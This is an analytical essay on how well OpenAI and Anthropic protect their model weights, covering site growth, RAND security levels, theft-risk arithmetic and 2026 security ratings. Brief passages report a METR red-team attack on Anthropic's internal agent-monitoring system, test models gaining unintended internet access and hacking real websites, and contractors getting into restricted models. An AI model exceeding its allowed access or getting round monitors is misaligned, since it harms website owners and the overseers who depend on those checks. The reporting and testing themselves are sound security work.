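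The developers' own choices provide firmer evidence. Much of their recent growth has been in buildings they did not design. xAI built Colossus 1 for its own use before SpaceX bought the company, and Anthropic rented all of it in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have also been looking for 20 to 30 MW sites to use while larger ones are delayed, and most space that is available quickly has already been designed. Anthropic has not yet focused on physical security, even for its prototype isolated environments.

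Planned campuses offer a better chance because developers can still put security requirements into the plans. OpenAI and Anthropic are both in this position, since SB Energy's 10 GW campus for OpenAI has only been announced and Anthropic is just starting to lease data centers directly. Both companies know what the draft asks for. Thiergart and colleagues thank the security chiefs of OpenAI and Fluidstack and several Anthropic employees for contributing, though they may not all endorse the result. No developer has publicly committed to building a campus to the draft's requirements.

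Step 3 is therefore mostly false for protections based on accounts and software, which can reach a new site when it opens. Chip-based protections arrive with new hardware, and providers already offer Nvidia's latest. Step 3 is probably true today for buildings and staff. That could change, because the delay comes more from developers renting finished space and leaving security requirements out of new designs than from the difficulty of the work.

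### Keeping the best model in a few places

A developer can add computing power without making more copies of its best model. RAND's SL3 recommendations include keeping weights in a small number of centrally managed locations, and developers could use their other sites for smaller models. In the earlier illustration, a developer with 30 sites would have an 8 percent chance of losing its best model if it kept copies at 3 of them, compared with 30 percent if it kept copies at all 30. It could also concentrate its vetted staff and shielded rooms at those three sites.

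Anthropic has at least one model that it could keep this way. The August report describes two successors to Claude Mythos 5, called Model 1 and Model 2. The newsletter writer thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that Anthropic did not expect to use Model 1 widely and planned to use the more capable Model 2 only internally. Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. thezvi suggested that Anthropic might have held Model 2 back because it was specialized for internal work, because it was too dangerous to release, or because a release might help competitors move faster. thezvi did not list preventing theft as a possible reason, although keeping a model internal makes theft easier to prevent.

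An internal model can still have many copies. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reported that Anthropic's researchers were using Model 2 heavily for tasks such as writing software and automating engineering. Anthropic has not published the number of sites that run it.

Limiting who may use a model is also different from limiting where its weights are stored. According to rud.is, Mythos 5 was available only by invitation, while Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, which had the same weights but broader filters to block dangerous requests. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights from any site would have Mythos 5 without the filters. Access restrictions can also fail without exposing the weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that a few outside contractors had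 obtained a key that let them send requests to restricted models. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks but did not get its weights.

The main drawback of keeping a model in a few places is that it limits capacity. In the earlier inference example, 100 sites served a trillion tokens a day. If each were a 25 MW building, together they would need 2.5 GW, twice as much as today's largest campus. A developer would have to take that power from training or limit how many customers could use its best model. Concentrating a public service also means sending far more data out of each site, so each site's egress limit has to be looser.

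Distance is a smaller problem. Light takes about a tenth of a second to travel 10,000 km through optical fiber and back, which a customer would hardly notice in an answer that takes several seconds. An AI agent that sends 200 requests one after another would take about 20 seconds longer, and the delay would matter more for a voice service.

Internal models avoid some of these costs because they have fewer users and their output can stay on the developer's own network. To get more out of a few secure machines, Thiergart and colleagues suggest having the best model plan experiments inside a weight enclave and having less capable models outside it run them.

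Fewer sites are also easier to disable, and IAPS expects adversaries to attempt sabotage as well as theft. Suppose that in a given year each site has a 1 percent chance of theft and a 2 percent chance of being disabled by an attack or accident. With one site, the developer has a 2 percent chance of losing all its capacity for the model. A second site cuts the chance of a total shutdown to 0.04 percent and raises the chance of theft to 2 percent. A third adds another percentage point of theft risk but almost no further protection against a total shutdown. These figures assume that the sites fail independently, so the developer would have to put them far apart. Sites in the same region can be hit together, as when the Iranian strikes in March damaged three Amazon data centers.

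A shutdown takes away computing power, but the model survives if the developer has an encrypted backup elsewhere. Two distant sites are enough for a research model that can run at half capacity for a while. A public service that can't lose more than a tenth of its capacity at once needs at least ten equal sites. If each site has a 1 percent risk of theft, the combined risk is almost 10 percent.

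## Whether hardening has kept pace so far

Anthropic protects its model weights with more controls than it had in 2024, but it also stores them with more companies and in more buildings. Its security may have kept pace by one measure and fallen behind by another.

### Level, gap and share

The simplest measure of hardening is the security level a developer has reached, such as SL3. Another is the chance that a capable state steals the weights in a given year, which reflects the gap between the developer's defenses and the state's abilities. A third is what share of the sites holding the weights meet a given security level.

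RAND's rule about the worst-protected copy ties the level to the share, because a developer at SL3 must have every copy at SL3. In practice, people often judge a company by its general security program or its best sites. On that looser usage, the level can rise while the gap and the share get worse, as in this invented example:

| | Year 1 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites with a live copy | 3 | 30 |
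| Level of the best site | SL3 | SL4 |
| Level of the worst site | SL2 | SL2 |
| Sites at SL3 or above | 2 (67%) | 12 (40%) |
| Serious attempts by states per year | 2 | 6 |
| Chance that any one attempt succeeds | 10% | 5% |
| Chance of at least one theft in the year | 19% | 26% |

This developer has raised its best site to SL4 and halved each attacker's chance of success. But it now has 18 sites below SL3, up from one, and RAND's rule would rate it SL2 throughout. The yearly chance of theft has risen because states now make six attempts a year instead of two. At two attempts a year, it would have fallen to about 10 percent.

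The gap can also widen while a developer's defenses stay the same. RAND defined its attacker classes by people, time and money, and AI tools let attackers do more with the same resources. Anthropic's September threat intelligence report (2026) said that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individual operators, based on cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. These cases include only attackers Anthropic caught, so they don't show how much stronger a state's best teams have become. But if ten criminals can now do what used to take a hundred people, controls that met SL3 in 2024 may no longer meet it.

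### The record from 2024 to early 2026

RAND warned in 2024 that if AI improved rapidly, adequate security would require much more investment than developers appeared on course to make. RAND was judging the field as a whole and did not rate individual companies.

Judging by the controls it has announced, Anthropic did what it planned in 2024 and somewhat more. In October of that year it published 17 security measures it intended to have in place for its next safety standard, and said that many already were. Staff who wanted access to weights would need a hardware login device, a stated reason and another employee's approval. The company would also plant fake model weights to catch intruders and sweep its premises for hidden surveillance devices. The list did not include egress limits, which Anthropic added in May 2025. The ten main controls it described in August 2026 included two-person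 approval, approved-software lists and central monitoring, all of which were on the 2024 list in some form.

An outside assessment in April 2025 was much harsher. The consultancy Gladstone AI concluded that all the new American data centers for advanced AI were vulnerable to Chinese espionage, as Perrigo reported in TIME (*Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*). Gladstone told the magazine that an unredacted version of its report had circulated inside the Trump White House, so readers of the public version had to take part of the case on trust. A blanket verdict also can't show whether some data centers are much better protected than others, which one would need to know to measure the share.

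A month later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated its ASL-3 standard, which required it to protect the weights from theft as well as make the model harder to misuse. The standard covered state-sponsored programs only if they used "broad-based and non-targeted techniques", according to the policy text quoted in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, the post that began the dispute over cloud staff.

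In the month it activated the standard, Anthropic also narrowed it, excluding sophisticated insiders in a revision it called minor. The company had added more than 100 controls, but changing the standard just before meeting it made its progress harder to judge from outside.

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is easily confused with RAND's SL3. Both are aimed at criminal groups and industrial spies, but SL3 should also stop an insider with real access and modest resources. ASL-3 promises controls against basic insider risk but excludes sophisticated insiders, a term that includes people with lasting access to the systems that process weights. A company could therefore meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

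In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with what it called a comprehensive rewrite. Under the new version, it would publish Risk Reports on all its deployed models and safety roadmaps with detailed goals. The change gives outsiders more information about Anthropic's current security and its plans for it. But Anthropic still writes the reports itself and sets the goals that readers can use to check its progress.

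Anthropic's first Risk Report, published the same month, lists the security of its weights among the measures that keep its models from helping people make chemical and biological weapons. The concern there is a thief who wants a model without its safety filters. A rival government might instead steal the weights to speed up its own AI research, and might put far more effort into the theft.

Outside reviewers looked at other parts of the report. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on the risks of automated research. In April, Anthropic authorized its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to request outside reviews of later reports. The trust did not request one for the August report, according to thezvi.

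### What Anthropic conceded in August 2026

The August Risk Report covers events up to July 15, 2026. According to rud.is, Anthropic wrote in an appendix that its protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that chain together newly discovered flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, including itself, meets the higher bar of stopping these last two groups.

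The technology writer Hamza Faisal goes further in his summary, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026). He writes that Anthropic considered its security not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, and that it was investing heavily to improve. If that paraphrase is accurate, Anthropic now regards as inadequate the kind of protection it chose for Opus 4 fifteen months earlier. A developer can maintain or even improve its security and still conclude that it has fallen behind the threat.

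Anthropic's admission that a state could steal from it should be taken seriously, because a company gains little by publicizing such a weakness. Its claim about its rivals is weaker evidence, because it can't inspect their systems and a shortfall shared by every company reflects less badly on any one of them.

rud.is also relays three reasons Anthropic gave for expecting the job to get harder. The one closest to the argument about growth is that the attack surface expands as new computing power comes online with providers whose security is at different stages of maturity. This is an important statement, because it comes from a developer that has gone from two main providers to at least six in about a year and knows what it found at each. It also fits the case in which an attacker looks for the worst site, where a few badly run buildings matter more than the average. But it is a statement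 about direction. Anthropic did not publish a rating for any provider, so outsiders can't tell whether the least mature one is slightly behind the others or several years behind.

Anthropic also expects AI models to improve faster than defenses mature, making attackers too skilled for defenders to stop reliably. This would increase the risk even for a developer with a single site.

The remaining reason concerns motive. Someone who wants to use Claude without its safeguards can open an account under a false name, train an imitation on Claude's answers, or steal the weights. Anthropic has been making the first two harder by checking customers' identities, keeping more of their data for review and disguising the model's reasoning, which makes theft more attractive by comparison. The effect is probably strongest for groups that would have settled for an imitation, but most of them lack a state's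 ability to steal the weights. A state that wants the newest model for its own research has good reason to steal them either way.

### The December 2026 ratings

On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3, according to Faisal. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) gives the same rating. Reuters could not independently verify the *Financial Times* report.

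Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts OpenAI and Anthropic "at or below" SL3, which could mean as low as SL1. Brianna Rosen, who once worked on the White House's National Security Council and has examined security at both companies, said that they were "not even fully" at SL3. Her remark fits "just below" better, and suggests that each company has most of the SL3 measures but not all.

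A reported rating of "just below SL3" doesn't distinguish between a company that has nearly all the SL3 measures at every site and one that has all of them at most sites but far fewer at the rest. The first company might need only one more company-wide program to reach SL3. The second company's problem grows with every poorly secured new site, and an attacker with time for only one attempt would target one of its weak sites.

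Anthropic disputed the description of the assessments and said that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. That is a fair objection to fine distinctions, such as whether a company is at SL3 or just below it. An assessor without access can rate a company too low by missing secret defenses, or too high by taking its public account at face value.

One test suggests that security might not look any better to reviewers with more access. According to rud.is, a METR employee with inside access spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking the system that monitors AI agents inside Anthropic, and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic has since fixed some of them. Anthropic had put effort into this system, but it watches for misbehaving AI and is separate from the defenses around the weights, so the result applies to those defenses only loosely.

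The argument over access hardly matters for theft by a state, because RAND's reported rating puts Anthropic below SL4 and Anthropic's August report excludes state attackers from the scope of its protections. The rating and the report differ on whether the company could stop a well-organized criminal gang and a determined insider.

The security level these companies need may be rising. Faisal reports that on December 2 the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. A state that stole the model behind such a discovery might be able to reproduce the discovery. If models that can help break encryption are among a state's top priorities, they need SL5 instead of SL4. A developer at SL3 would then be two levels short instead of one, even if its own security had not changed.

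### Three researchers inside OpenAI

In September 2026, news organizations reported that outsiders had used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) identified them as three researchers in India from Hacktron, a small security firm. They were working within a bug-hunting program, in which a company invites outsiders to find and report flaws (Rao, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, 2026).

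The Hacktron team had three people, far fewer than the ten experienced professionals RAND assumed for an OC3 attack, the kind that SL3 should stop. If the team could have reached the weights, OpenAI would be below SL3. It is unclear whether they got near any system that held the weights. A company can protect its customer service, staff accounts and weight storage separately, so a breach of one may not expose the others.

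Getting in is still a large part of the work of stealing weights. In a network version of the earlier three-step illustration, an attacker might have a 20 percent chance of getting in and a 1 percent chance of completing the theft. If AI tools made entry almost certain, the chance of theft would rise to about 5 percent, even if the defenses around the weights stayed just as strong. Egress limits and two-person approval would then become more valuable because they protect the later steps.

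The episode is also an example of hardening, because a developer that learns about a flaw from three researchers can close it before an intelligence service finds it. The developer's security team can use the same AI tools. One successful intrusion can't show whether attackers or defenders gain more from those tools. Finding out would take similar tests each year, with the same budget and rules, and a record of how far each team got.

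### Money and staff

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the developers' spending on cybersecurity does not match what they say about the risks. She thinks they could do a lot more and that the government should require it. Faisal reports no figure for either company's security budget, so her comparison is an experienced official's judgment that readers can't check.

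A company's total security spending would be hard to interpret by itself. Anthropic's minimum number of sites rose from three at the end of 2025 to eight in late 2026, so if it had doubled its spending on guards and locks over that time, it would be spending a quarter less per site. OpenAI expects to spend about three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025. If its security budget doubled over the same period, it would shrink by a third relative to compute spending. A doubling might still be ample for software controls, which engineers can write once and reuse.

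A budget also leaves out what is probably the largest burden, the restrictions on how companies work. Rosen said that better protection would require companies to cut their systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can access. Mehta said these measures could slow the development of new models.

The 1,000 vetted guards that the draft SL5 standard would require for 100 sites would cost $200 million a year, assuming $200,000 each. That is 0.4 percent of the $50 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026. Confidential computing slowed training on eight chips by at least 10 percent in the tests on Nvidia's Blackwell hardware. Half of OpenAI's compute budget went to research and training in 2025. If half does again in 2026, a 10 percent slowdown across that half would waste $2.5 billion, more than ten times the cost of the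 guards. The true loss would be lower because many experiments don't run across eight or more chips. This rough calculation also leaves out whatever researchers lose by working on an isolated network, which Anthropic has only begun to measure in its prototypes.

A developer could easily afford a large security staff and still be reluctant to adopt SL4, because the expense is a small part of the burden and the rest is slower development of its next model.

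### What the absence of a known theft is worth

The *Financial Times* account, as Faisal relays it, concerns vulnerability, and neither it nor the rud.is summary of Anthropic's August report describes a theft. The most capable models that RAND counted as irreversibly leaked were earlier cases, and a leak becomes known because someone publishes the files. A state that stole a model for its own use would have strong reason to keep the theft secret, and it could run the model on its own chips, where the developer couldn't monitor its use.

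The lack of reported thefts is less reassuring if thefts often stay secret. Suppose a developer is equally likely to be well protected, with a 2 percent chance of theft each year, or badly protected, with a 30 percent chance. If every theft became public, two years without a reported theft would raise the probability that the developer is well protected from 50 to 66 percent. If only one theft in four became public, the probability would rise to just 54 percent.

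Developers sometimes miss problems for a long time. thezvi noted that Anthropic had run an evaluation in which its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company noticed only during a large review of past tests, which it began after similar trouble at OpenAI. Anthropic may monitor access to weights much better than it monitors test runs, but a thief would also try to hide, which the models in those tests mostly didn't do.

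### Why neither company has reached SL4

Step 4 of the argument blames growth for keeping developers away from state-resistant security. Growth has at least two rivals as an explanation, stronger attackers and low priority, and each would leave different traces:

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The weights are in too many places | Developers with few sites and operators get closer to SL4 than developers with many |
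| Attackers have become stronger | Developers install the SL4 measures, and attackers of the same size and budget get further each year anyway |
| Security has low priority | Cheap measures arrive on time, while those that slow research slip |

When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it had two main compute providers and a handful of sites. It had not reached SL4, and it already excluded targeted attacks by states from the threats it aimed to stop. Growth since then could have made SL4 harder to reach, but it can't explain why Anthropic had not reached it by that point.

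Comparing the companies doesn't support the growth explanation much either. Anthropic has added operators much faster than OpenAI over the past year, yet the *Financial Times* reported the same rating for both, though such a coarse rating could miss a difference. The best test would be SpaceXAI, which had almost 90 percent of its compute at two sites at the end of 2025, and Google, which mostly uses its own buildings, but the ratings leave out both. If Anthropic is right that no frontier developer can resist a state, having few sites or owning them is not enough to stop one.

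Better attackers can explain why a company with more controls than before is no safer, and the Hacktron intrusion and Anthropic's threat report both point that way. But they can't explain why Anthropic's isolated networks were still prototypes in October 2026. RAND published its list of SL4 measures in 2024, and whether a developer has installed them doesn't depend on how much hackers have improved since.

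Anthropic's record is consistent with security being a low priority. The company adopted login checks, approval rules and software lists, which take up little of researchers' time. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within two years, and it has been measuring how much they reduce productivity. Neuberger and Rosen interpret the situation similarly. But a company that cared a lot about security might also move slowly here, because some of the hardware doesn't exist yet and a badly designed isolated network could lead researchers to use unsafe workarounds. The task force behind the draft SL5 standard, which wants strong security more than most, doesn't expect it before 2028.

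The explanations also overlap. When a developer rents a finished building because customers are waiting and leaves its physical security for later, it adds a place to protect and gives security a low priority in a single decision. An outsider who saw only the result could not tell how much each explanation contributed.

To tell these explanations apart, the same assessors would need to inspect each of one developer's sites with full access, then do so again a year later. If the old sites had improved while new ones opened below standard, growth would be the likely obstacle. If no site had moved toward SL4, even the old ones, the number of sites would explain little of the lack of progress.
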